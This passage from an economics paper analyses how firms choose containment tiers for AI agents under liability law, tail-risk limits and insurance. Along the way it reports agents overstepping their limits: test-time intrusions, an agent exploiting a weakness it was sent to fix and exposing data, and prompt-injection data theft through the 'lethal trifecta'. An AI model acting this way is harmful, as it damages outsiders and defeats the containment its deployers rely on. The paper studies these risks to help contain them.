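- Review and recovery can shrink the recoverable part of the harm towards zero.
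- They do nothing to the irreversible part, which falls only if the firm removes the agent's ability to take the action.
- Each irreversible event costs at least some amount θ.

Let p be the probability, in the worst scenario, of an irreversible event that loses the firm at least θ. If p is below 1%, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at least θ × p/0.01, even if everything else is perfectly recovered. If this minimum exceeds the firm's limit, the firm can meet the limit only by withholding the permission that makes the event possible. In the paper's example of a customer-service agent, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.6% per session, so the minimum is about $30,000, far above the firm's limit of $2,500.

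The conclusion follows from the premises but depends mostly on the third. A person who must approve a deletion beforehand can stop it, even if nobody could reverse it afterwards. In an earlier simulation in the same paper, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens in proportion if review can block the action.

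Their conclusion may still hold in practice. In their example, the expected shortfall with no permission withheld is about $148,000, so review would have to stop more than 98% of the irreversible harm to meet the limit. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action stopped only 60% of the unrequested ones. High volume adds to the difficulty. In the earlier simulation, the chance of an irreversible event after review is about 0.00066 per session, or about 660 events a year at a million sessions.

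A firm can withhold a permission from the agent and still get the job done. Nagaraj and Lee also count it as prevention if the firm sends the action through a separate process that doesn't use an agent and has its own authorisation.

The cost-benefit objection to their model is that it selects the cheapest containment that meets the limit and leaves out the value of the agent's work. Suppose letting the maintenance agent delete customers' old backups saves $500,000 a year but carries a 0.5% chance each year of destroying data nobody can restore, at a total cost of $20 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the permission is worth a net $400,000 a year. But the average loss over the worst 1% of years is $10 million. A firm whose limit on that average is lower would withhold the permission, giving up $500,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $100,000.

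Irreversibility alone can't justify that price, since deleting an unneeded file is also irreversible. The price is easier to defend if the loss would bankrupt the firm, or fall on people who never agreed to the risk and whom money could not compensate. Nagaraj and Lee think some actions should be impossible rather than merely expensive, which is a judgement about values that no estimate of p can settle. The reply also depends on the 0.5% being roughly right. At 3%, the expected loss would be $600,000, and both approaches would mean withholding the permission.

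### The value of waiting

A firm that doesn't know the incident rate may do better to wait before granting a permission. Suppose the permission is worth $500,000 a year before losses, and the annual chance of destroying backups is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4%. The expected annual loss is then $100,000 or $800,000, which averages $450,000, so granting the permission now is worth $50,000 a year. If the firm waits a year and learns the true rate, it will grant the permission only if the rate is the lower one, in which case the permission is worth $400,000 a year. The chance of that is 50%, so waiting is worth $200,000 a year on average from the second year on. Over five years, the firm expects to gain $800,000 by waiting and $250,000 by granting the permission now.

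This advantage exists only if the permission is hard to take back, perhaps because the staff who used to do the job have left. A firm that could revoke it after a year would do better to start now, collect the extra $50,000 and stop if the rate proved high. Keeping the permission revocable, for instance by retaining some staff, may be cheaper than waiting.

Waiting also helps only if new information arrives. A year without an incident at one deployment would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%. Two hundred similar deployments would provide much more information, because they would average about one incident a year at the lower rate and eight at the higher. But somebody has to run those deployments and report the results, which won't happen if every firm waits for the others. If all 200 use the same model, a year without incidents may also mean only that no attacker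 has found its flaw yet.

The same reasoning can favour postponing containment. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* cites versions of the Gordon–Loeb model that cover when to invest as well as how much. A firm that may not need a separate machine has some reason to delay paying for one. The firm bears the cost of the delay if it withholds the risky permission in the meantime, but other people bear much of that cost if it lets the agent run with weak containment.

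### Break-even analysis

When a firm can't estimate its expected loss, it can calculate how likely or how large a loss would have to be to justify the next tier. Moving the maintenance agent from tier B to tier C costs an extra $450,000 a year, so it pays off if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by at least $450,000 divided by the loss from an incident.

| Loss per incident | Drop in yearly chance needed to justify C | One incident prevented every |
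|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 22.5 percentage points | 4 years |
| $8 million | 5.6 points | 18 years |
| $50 million | 0.9 points | 111 years |
| $500 million | 0.09 points | 1,111 years |

The firm then has to judge only whether the true figure is above or below the threshold. If the firm counts just its own loss of $2 million, C could be worth its cost only when the chance of an incident under B is at least 22.5%. The firm estimates that chance at 8%, so it can reject C even if the true chance is twice that. With a loss of $8 million, the estimated drop of 7 percentage points is too close to the threshold for the firm to tell whether C is worth its cost. With a loss of $50 million, C is worth its cost unless B already prevents nearly all incidents.

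If the plausible range includes the threshold, the firm could pay for better information or look for a cheaper way to limit the largest losses. It should write the range down before calculating the threshold, so it isn't tempted to adjust the range to get the answer it prefers.

Nagaraj and Lee describe a related method from banking, reverse stress testing, which starts from an institution's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) also studies scenarios without first assigning them probabilities, here outages that hit almost every policyholder at once.

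Break-even analysis can also use real incident counts, such as the three in 141,006 test runs (one in 47,000) from Anthropic's first search. Suppose stricter isolation would have prevented all three and cost $10 a run. It would have been worth buying if the average incident's total cost to everyone was more than $470,000. But three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval goes from one in 16,000 runs to one in 228,000, which puts the break-even cost per incident between $160,000 and $2.3 million. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the search missed an incident and runs that share a faulty set-up don't fail independently.

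## How liability rules change the choice of containment

The maintenance firm stays with tier B because it ignores most of the harm its agent can do to other people. Liability law can change this by making the firm pay for that harm. The liability share is the fraction of the outside loss that the deployer expects to pay. If it is high enough, the firm will move to tier C, the best choice for everyone. A lower share may compensate some victims without changing the firm's containment.

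### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care a court thinks it owed. Economists usually set due care at the level that minimises the total cost to everyone, as *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) does when comparing the two rules.

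For the maintenance firm, moving from B to C costs an extra $450,000 a year and lowers the chance of an incident from 0.08 to 0.01. That avoids an expected loss of

0.07 × $8 million = $560,000,

so C is due care. The table shows the firm's yearly cost under each rule if it always pays in full when it is liable.

| Tier | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no added containment | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
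| B: container with allow-list | $310,000 | $790,000 | $790,000 |
| C: separate machine, no network | $620,000 | $680,000 | $620,000 |

Both rules lead the firm to choose C, but negligence does so only if the court sets the right standard. If the court counted only the harm to outsiders, it would credit C with avoiding 0.07 × $6 million, or $420,000, which is less than C's extra cost. It would then accept B as due care, and the firm would stay at B. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, and the firm compares the tiers itself.

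The rules also differ in who bears the harm that remains under C, which averages $60,000 a year. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the firm has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to use the agent. Suppose the agent's work is worth $650,000 a year before the costs in the table. Under negligence the firm deploys it and gains $30,000, although the total cost, including the harm to victims, is $680,000. Under strict liability the firm would bear that full cost, so it doesn't deploy the agent. Shavell makes the same point about drivers, who may drive carefully but too much if pedestrians bear the harm from the remaining accidents.

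The difference between strict liability and negligence can be large when a firm chooses how widely to deploy. In Choi's model of AI deployment, full strict liability would give the finance firm the same costs as the planner, and its deployment would fall from 1.84 to 0.53. Under a negligence rule that required the planner's level of defence for each unit of deployment, it would fall only to about 1.65. The firm would gain 1.35 under that rule, and others would lose 1.84.

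Shavell finds that the liability rule doesn't matter when the victims are the firm's own customers and know how risky each seller is, because they will pay more for a safer service. If customers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones, liability has to give sellers an incentive to take care. Strict liability does so even when customers misjudge the risk, provided that money can compensate them for the harm.

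Victims can sometimes prevent harm too, for example by keeping backups. A customer who expects full compensation for lost data has less reason to keep backups. Courts can respond by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims, but customers who take care are still compensated, so they may use a risky service too much. Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives about how much of a risky activity to do.

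### When the deployer pays only part of the harm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model firms that deploy agents and choose how much effort to put into checking their work. Each firm chooses effort v at a cost κ(v), which rises faster as effort increases. More checking raises s, the share of agents' output that people can verify. The harm from unverified output is

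(1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of agent work and τ measures how well the agents follow human intent. If firms bear a fraction ϑ of this harm, they choose effort so that

κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × s′,

where s′ is the gain in the verifiable share from a little more total effort. A planner would set ϑ to 1. Because the marginal cost κ′ rises with effort, any lower value leads to less checking than is best for everyone. If κ is proportional to v² and s′ is constant, firms that bear half the harm do half as much checking as they should.

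Full liability might not bring ϑ up to 1, because ϑ also accounts for the benefits that a firm's checking brings to other firms. Catalini and colleagues point out that this checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms use. Full liability makes a firm pay for all the harm its own agents cause, but doesn't reward it for making other firms' agents safer.

The next table applies different liability shares to the maintenance firm under strict liability. It compares smooth containment spending (the curve with a best total of $300,000) with the choice among tiers.

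| Liability share | Containment spending on the smooth curve | Avoidable cost to everyone on that curve | Tier chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $200,000 | B |
| 25% | $165,000 | $69,000 | B |
| 50% | $216,000 | $22,000 | B |
| 75% | $261,000 | $4,000 | C |
| 100% | $300,000 | $0 | C |

On the smooth curve, a 25% share removes about two thirds of the waste, and raising the share from 75% to 100% saves only $4,000 a year. With tiers, the firm stays with B until it expects to pay about 74% of the $6 million. At that share, its total loss from an incident is $2 million + 0.74 × $6 million, just over the $6.43 million at which C becomes cheaper than B. At 50%, the firm would pay victims an average of $240,000 a year but have as many incidents as before.

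Under a negligence rule, a firm will choose C even if it bears a lower share of the outside loss. A firm that chooses C owes victims nothing, so C costs it $620,000. B costs it $310,000 plus its share of the $480,000 expected outside loss, so C is cheaper once that share exceeds 310/480, or about 65%.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. They can lose at most $30,000, so they take only as much care as they would if the harm were $30,000.

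Suppose the maintenance firm can lose at most K in an incident, including its own loss. Under strict liability, B costs $150,000 + 0.08K and C costs $600,000 + 0.01K, so the firm moves to C only if K exceeds the same $6.43 million as before.

Under negligence, B costs the same, but C costs $620,000 whatever K is, because the firm then bears only its own expected loss of $20,000. It moves to C if K exceeds

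$470,000 / 0.08 ≈ $5.88 million.

Under strict liability, a firm with $6 million to lose prefers B, which costs $630,000 against $660,000 for C, because C still leaves a 1% chance of losing everything. Under negligence, C removes the firm's liability to others, which saves another $40,000 a year and makes C cheaper than B. A firm with $4 million would choose B under either rule. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can lead a firm to take the best level of care even if its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause.

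On the smooth curve under strict liability, containment spending rises gradually with the firm's assets. A firm with less than $500,000 to lose would spend nothing, because the first dollar spent would save it less than a dollar.

Shavell's 1986 model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. Under strict liability, a firm that would lose everything in an incident would lose any dollar it hadn't spent on containment, so spending that dollar costs it less than a dollar on average. The effect is small for the maintenance firm because incidents are rare. If the firm pays for containment out of the same assets it would use to pay damages, it needs about $6.51 million in starting assets to choose C under strict liability, and $6.03 million under negligence.

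Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* argues that a firm that can pay only half the harm behaves differently from one that victims sue only half the time. It also disputes the claim that both problems are always less serious under negligence. The difference between the two firms matters for containment that limits damage. Suppose a cap on the number of machines an agent can update would reduce the total loss from an incident from $8 million to $6 million by sparing outsiders $2 million. A firm with only $5 million to lose gains nothing from the cap, because it loses all of it either way. A rich firm that victims sue half the time saves an average of $1 million per incident. A firm with too few assets to cover the harm therefore has a weaker incentive to prevent incidents, and may have no incentive to make large ones smaller.

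Firms can also limit the assets they expose to liability by putting their riskiest agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, or by hiring a small contractor to run them. One response, which Shavell (2005) analyses, is to require a minimum level of assets or insurance.

### What lowers the liability share

Victims can't claim for harm they don't notice, such as the intrusions that Anthropic had to tell two organisations about in 2026. Even a victim who notices may not be able to trace the harm, because an agent using valid credentials can look like an ordinary user. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes this by having the firm minimise

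x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where x is spending on care, p the chance of an accident, q the chance that a victim sues, h the harm and y the firm's assets. A low q reduces care just as a lower h would.

Logs can raise q, which gives a strictly liable firm some reason to keep fewer of them. Under negligence, the firm also has a reason to keep good logs, since they can help it prove it took due care. A legal duty to keep records would therefore be more valuable under strict liability.

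The deployer also pays a smaller share of the losses when they are small and spread over many people. If three customers lose $2 million each, all of them will probably sue. If 60,000 people lose $100 each, the total is the same $6 million, but almost none will sue alone. Group lawsuits can help where the law allows them and somebody is willing to organise one.

Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, which is lost money without injury or damage to property. The European Parliament and Council's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also excludes such loss as a basis for claims under it. Much of the harm from an office agent is likely to be purely economic, such as a day's lost sales or a payment to the wrong supplier.

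Contracts can further reduce the share of losses that the deployer bears. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. This may be efficient if the client can judge the agent's risks and gets a lower price in return. It is harder to defend if the client knows only how risky such agents are on average. A waiver also doesn't bind third parties who never signed it.

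Several small gaps can be enough to change the firm's choice. If victims detect and trace 90% of the harm, bring claims for 90% of that, and the law covers 90% of what they claim, the liability share is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%.

Under strict liability, the maintenance firm would stay with B because it falls just short of the 74% needed for it to switch. Under negligence, it would choose C.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

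A common answer in law and economics is to hold liable the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in a model increases the yearly chance of an $8 million incident by 1 percentage point in each of 200 deployments. The expected loss is $16 million a year. Each deployer could block the flaw with a filter costing $50,000 a year, or $10 million in total. If the developer could fix it for $2 million a year, making the developer liable instead of the deployers would save $8 million a year.

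The deployer can usually set an agent's permissions well at lower cost than the developer can. The maintenance firm knows that its agent doesn't need to delete firewall logs, while the developer may not know that the logs exist. A developer liable for every deployer's loose permissions might restrict what all its customers can do, including those with good containment.

Which party is liable matters less if the developer and deployer bargain well, since fees can pass liability costs from one to the other, as in Tsoy's model. That depends on both being able to pay. A deployer with few assets has little reason to pay extra for a safer model, because it would never pay for most of the harm. Making the developer liable as well could help, since the developer could refuse to supply deployers that won't accept basic limits.

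Preventing many incidents requires precautions from both the developer and the maintenance firm. Splitting the outside loss between them under strict liability can weaken both parties' incentives. If each paid half, the firm would stay with B. A negligence rule avoids this problem if a party owes the full amount when it alone failed to take due care. If the developer had taken due care and the firm had not, the firm would face the whole $6 million. Courts would have to decide what precautions each party should have taken, which is difficult while standards for agents are still changing.

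For tests like those behind the incidents of summer 2026, a contract between the developer and the testing firm could make one of them responsible for checking for an internet connection and liable for failing to do so. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that such incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, before anyone sells a product.

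### Punitive damages for harm nobody could pay for

Some possible losses exceed what any company could pay or any insurer would cover, so ordinary liability gives firms little reason to prevent them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm closely related to an uninsurable risk, courts could add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk that the firm took.

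Suppose that under tier B the maintenance agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, in addition to its 0.08 chance of an ordinary incident. The expected loss from a disaster is $1 million a year. To make the firm bear that amount, a court would add

$1 million / 0.08 = $12.5 million

to the damages for each ordinary incident. The firm would then pay for the disaster risk in advance, through incidents it can afford.

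This works well only if three conditions hold. The firm must be able to pay the larger award, which a company with $6 million can't. Containment that prevents ordinary incidents must also prevent disasters to a similar extent, or firms will guard against ordinary incidents rather than disasters. The court also needs a reasonable estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the right addition to the award would be only $125,000. Weil's proposal would also change existing law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

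Larger awards can also make up for harm that goes uncompensated. If the maintenance firm expects to pay for only half of the outside loss, raising every award by half would bring its liability share to 75%, enough for it to choose C under strict liability. Setting the increase requires only an estimate of how often victims recover their losses, which is easier to obtain than the probability of a catastrophe.

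### Can liability prevent useful deployment?

Firms rarely capture all the benefits of their work. Suppose the agent whose work is worth $650,000 a year to the firm also brings customers $200,000 a year in benefits that they don't pay for. With C, the total cost is $680,000, so using the agent makes everyone together $170,000 a year better off. The firm would deploy it under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would lose $30,000 a year. Strict liability prevented too much deployment in the earlier example, but here it prevents a useful deployment.

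Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that courts and regulators both make mistakes about which precautions a firm should take. They find that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient when an activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm that too few precautions could cause. For AI agents, this would mean protecting a deployer from lawsuits if it met an official containment standard. The argument depends on a competent regulator and on large benefits to others, so it is weak for an agent that mainly saves its deployer money.

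Excessive liability is more likely to stop firms from using agents than to distort their choice of containment. If the maintenance firm had to pay 150% of the outside loss, it would still choose C. On the smooth curve, it would spend $369,000 on containment instead of $300,000, which would raise the total cost to everyone by only about $10,000 a year. But its expected payments to victims under C would rise from $60,000 to $90,000, which could make a barely profitable agent unprofitable.

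Uncertainty about the law can have a similar effect. In BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), analysts and experts say companies are still working out, among other issues, who is liable when an agent's own actions cause a loss. A cautious firm might leave an agent unused because it can't estimate its liability, even if that liability would turn out to be small.

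### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised directive is the largest change to take effect so far. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

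The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and developers as manufacturers. It covers software used over the internet as well as installed software. As ActuIA explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault. A business that builds a commercial product on free software supplied non-commercially can be liable for defects in that software, but the software's original maker can't.

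This is narrower than strict liability in the economic models, because the victim must show that the product was defective. In many countries, though not Finland, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Other provisions help victims, and so should raise the liability share. Reed Smith describes new duties to disclose evidence, and a rule that lets courts presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. According to Inside Privacy, the changes will probably lead to more claims.

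The directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover the cost of the July intrusion. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses them privately. If an agent deleted a person's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them, but a business customer of the maintenance firm couldn't claim for lost order records. Data leaks come under separate privacy law. The directive also doesn't apply to services as such, so a firm that only uses an agent to do maintenance work may fall outside it.

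A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps by making it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over harm from AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

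In the United States, liability for agents still depends mostly on state law. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. A deployer can still raise other defences, such as that it took due care or that someone else caused the harm. The law removes one way of reducing the liability share to zero, but it doesn't create strict liability. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800, and few people would go to court over that amount.

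Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective AI products, and would hold deployers liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify a system. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published certain information about their models. This would put more of the liability on the professional, who decides how to use the tool but may be unable to fix a flaw in it.

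### Does legal exposure change what firms do?

The best evidence from information security concerns laws that require firms to tell people when their data have leaked. Such laws make lawsuits and bad publicity more likely, since victims learn who lost their data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The estimate uses identity theft reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and relies on states having adopted the laws at different times. It allows for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes over time.

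That effect is small compared with the effect of moving to a stronger tier. If it applied directly to the maintenance firm, the chance of an incident under B would fall from 0.08 to about 0.075, saving other people $29,000 a year, while moving to C would save them $420,000. A modest increase in legal exposure may lead firms to improve the containment they already have but not to adopt a stronger kind.

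The study also measured identity theft rather than firms' security, so some of the reduction may have come from people who froze their credit or changed their passwords after a warning. Disclosure laws apply to leaks of personal data, but an agent can do serious harm without leaking any, for example by deleting a customer's files or publishing harmful code.

Liability can also lead firms to shield their assets from claims instead of preventing harm. Some New York taxi owners borrowed against their operating licences even after courts had found them liable for accidents, which left less for the injured to collect. When an input is hazardous to make, large firms have tended to buy it from small firms with few assets. AI deployers could do the same with little effort, because an agent can run as easily under a subsidiary's account as under the parent company's.

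No study appears to have examined how liability affects the containment of AI agents. The EU directive could make one possible, because member states are adopting it at different times, as US states did with disclosure laws. But a company that sells the same agent across Europe will probably contain it the same way everywhere, which would hide any effect of national timing. Comparing how each firm treats private and business customers would be more informative. The directive covers the destruction of private data but excludes data used for work, so if liability affects containment, firms can be expected to tighten agents' access to private customers' files more than to business customers' files.

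## Insurance, minimum standards and limits on deployment

Liability does little to change the behaviour of a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes, or whose victims rarely sue. Governments can instead make the firm buy insurance, so that it pays for the risk through its premium, or they can regulate containment and deployment directly. Either way, somebody outside the firm has to find out how well it contains its agents.

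### How a premium can stand in for liability

Suppose the law requires the maintenance firm to carry insurance that pays the full $8 million cost of an incident, including the firm's own loss. A fair premium equals the average amount the insurer expects to pay out. For tier B that is 0.08 × $8 million, or $640,000 a year, and for C it is 0.01 × $8 million, or $80,000. The table compares premiums that depend on the tier with a single premium, P, that doesn't.

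| Tier | Cost of containment | Fair premium | Firm's total if the insurer sees the tier | Firm's total if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no added containment | $0 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 | P |
| B: container with allow-list | $150,000 | $640,000 | $790,000 | $150,000 + P |
| C: separate machine, no network | $600,000 | $80,000 | $680,000 | $600,000 + P |

If the insurer can see the tier, the firm picks C. Its costs are the same as under strict liability with full payment, but it needs only enough money for the premium, not $8 million in assets.

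If a firm is fully insured and the insurer can't see which tier it uses, containment costs the firm money and saves it nothing, so it picks A. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The insurer will expect it and charge $1.6 million. That is $920,000 more than the firm's total cost would be if it could prove that it used C, and it may be more than the agent is worth. A careful firm therefore has its own reason to want an inspection.

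Insurers can reduce moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays. When the premium is the same for every tier, the firm chooses as if the deductible were its whole loss. It moves from A to B once the deductible exceeds $1.25 million, and from B to C once the deductible exceeds $6.43 million. A deductible that high would leave the insurer covering less than $1.6 million of each loss. It would also work only if the firm had $6.43 million to lose, and compulsory insurance was meant to avoid relying on the firm's own assets.

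Audits address the problem more directly. Suppose the insurer charges $80,000 to any firm that promises C. A firm that breaks the promise and runs the agent at A saves $600,000 a year. If the penalty is $2 million, the insurer would have to audit at least 30% of its clients each year to make cheating unprofitable.

The insurer could save money by inspecting only after an incident and refusing to pay if the firm had broken its promise. But a firm with less than about $5.6 million to lose would still save money by secretly using weaker containment, and its victims might not be paid in full. The law could instead make the insurer pay the victims first and then reclaim what it can from the firm. This would protect the victims and give the insurer a strong reason to audit.

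This assumes that the policy pays for harm to outsiders. An ordinary liability policy pays only what the client legally owes. If the maintenance firm owes outsiders nothing and insures only its own $2 million, moving from B to C lowers its fair premium by $140,000 but costs $450,000, so it stays at B. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, which covers the United States, therefore recommends both strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain applications.

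### Silent cover and exclusions

*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it. The industry calls this unintended coverage "silent cover". It resembles the single premium P, because an insurer that never asked about agents charges the same for A as for C.

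The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and so stands to gain from it. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies.

General liability insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes optional clauses that the Insurance Services Office introduced in January 2026. The Office drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. An attorney interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more and more insurers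 file with state regulators to use these clauses.

Some insurers want to go further. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap*. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

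Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead, Claims Journal reported in August. Their policies matter more to the maintenance firm because they cover business interruption and system recovery. But these policies are usually written for a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access that the firm gave it on purpose. In one of the report's examples, which is close to the maintenance agent, a company lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber loss.

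An exclusion can improve containment, because the firm then bears the loss itself. If the maintenance firm had full cover for its own $2 million at a single price, it would choose A; with an exclusion, it would choose B. This works only if the firm knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says that many firms have lost cover without realising it (interview in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Such a firm takes as little care as if it were insured, but bears the losses itself. Its victims are worse off too, because they can no longer collect from an insurer.

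### Policies written for agents

A smaller group of insurers sells cover that names AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. About 53% of these were claims of cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. The researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, so they treat 53% as an upper bound.

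The largest AI liability limits listed are $50 million from AIUC and $25 million from Armilla. AIUC's public materials appear to cover 44 of the 55 threats. No product publicly covers the combined losses when one model fails at many clients at the same time.

Few of these policies seem to reward containment. AIUC is an exception because it ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) describes the standard as central to the company's plan to give firms a financial reason to reduce agents' risks. A more typical practitioner, quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, considers a client's access controls but could not confirm that insurers in general treat AI governance as a standard or decisive criterion.

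Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is open to data theft through prompt injection if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but current insurance products don't appear to price the combination directly. The researchers recommend that firms change the configuration before they rely on insurance, and that insurers make this change a condition of cover.

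An insurer could learn a lot by asking about those three abilities. The maintenance agent has all three under A. An allow-list narrows the third under B, and C removes the network connection. The answers would also help after an incident. Rosanes expects disputes in which a business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access.

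### What claims data can tell an insurer

To price tiers separately, an insurer needs to know how often each one fails, which the early record doesn't show. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that only deploy AI barely appear. Their incidents may be rare, or they may stay private because nobody sues. Insurers would also need the number of deployments to turn incident counts into probabilities, and a record of how each deployment was set up to estimate the value of containment.

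Insurance claims leave the same doubt. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that confirmed AI losses remain limited, but that in many other cases AI probably played a part and nobody can prove it. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* attributes the difficulty of proving an agent's role to sparse audit trails and behaviour that varies from one run to the next.

Insurers are nevertheless well placed to fill the gap. A single firm might need centuries to learn its own incident rate, but an insurer with 100 clients at tier B and 100 at tier C would expect about eight incidents a year at B and one at C. That would be a useful first comparison if the insurer had recorded each client's tier and the clients didn't all depend on one model.

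Insurers could set prices more precisely if they had detailed logs of what the agent did. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using these logs, called traces, to price risk for each task and customer. An insurer could charge more whenever the agent used administrator rights, so the maintenance firm would save money by withholding those rights from jobs that don't need them. The firm would also have a reason to leave risky steps out of the log, so the insurer would need records that the firm can't edit.

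The seller of the agent's work could also insure it. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to insure outcomes to become scarce and valuable as the cost of producing them falls. A seller that runs the agent and pays for its failures has good reason to contain it. Moral hazard remains if the customer sets the permissions, because the customer benefits from broad access while the seller pays for the incidents.

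### Do insurers make their clients more secure?

Insurers may act as private regulators because they can profit from reducing their clients' risk. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, an insurer that reduces this risk can win customers by offering lower premiums, and it profits from any further reduction after it has sold the policy. But this incentive is limited, because a client can move to a cheaper rival after its insurer has paid to improve its containment, and the rival then gets the benefit.

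Cyber insurance is the nearest test, and its evidence is mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits cyber insurers with raising security by requiring controls, sending applicants long questionnaires and charging well-protected firms less. That describes what insurers ask for, which may differ from what clients do after the policy starts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, gives a less favourable account in a submission to the US Treasury. FDD (2026) notes that the market has passed $14 billion in premiums but has persistent gaps in cover, volatile prices and underwriting that falls short of what policymakers expected.

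Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones wouldn't show whether insurance changes what firms do. Suppose an insurer turns away firms at A and accepts equal numbers at B and C. Its clients would average a 4.5% chance of an incident, compared with 20% for the firms it rejected, even if no firm had changed anything. A better study would follow firms whose insurer introduced a new requirement and compare them with similar firms whose insurers didn't.

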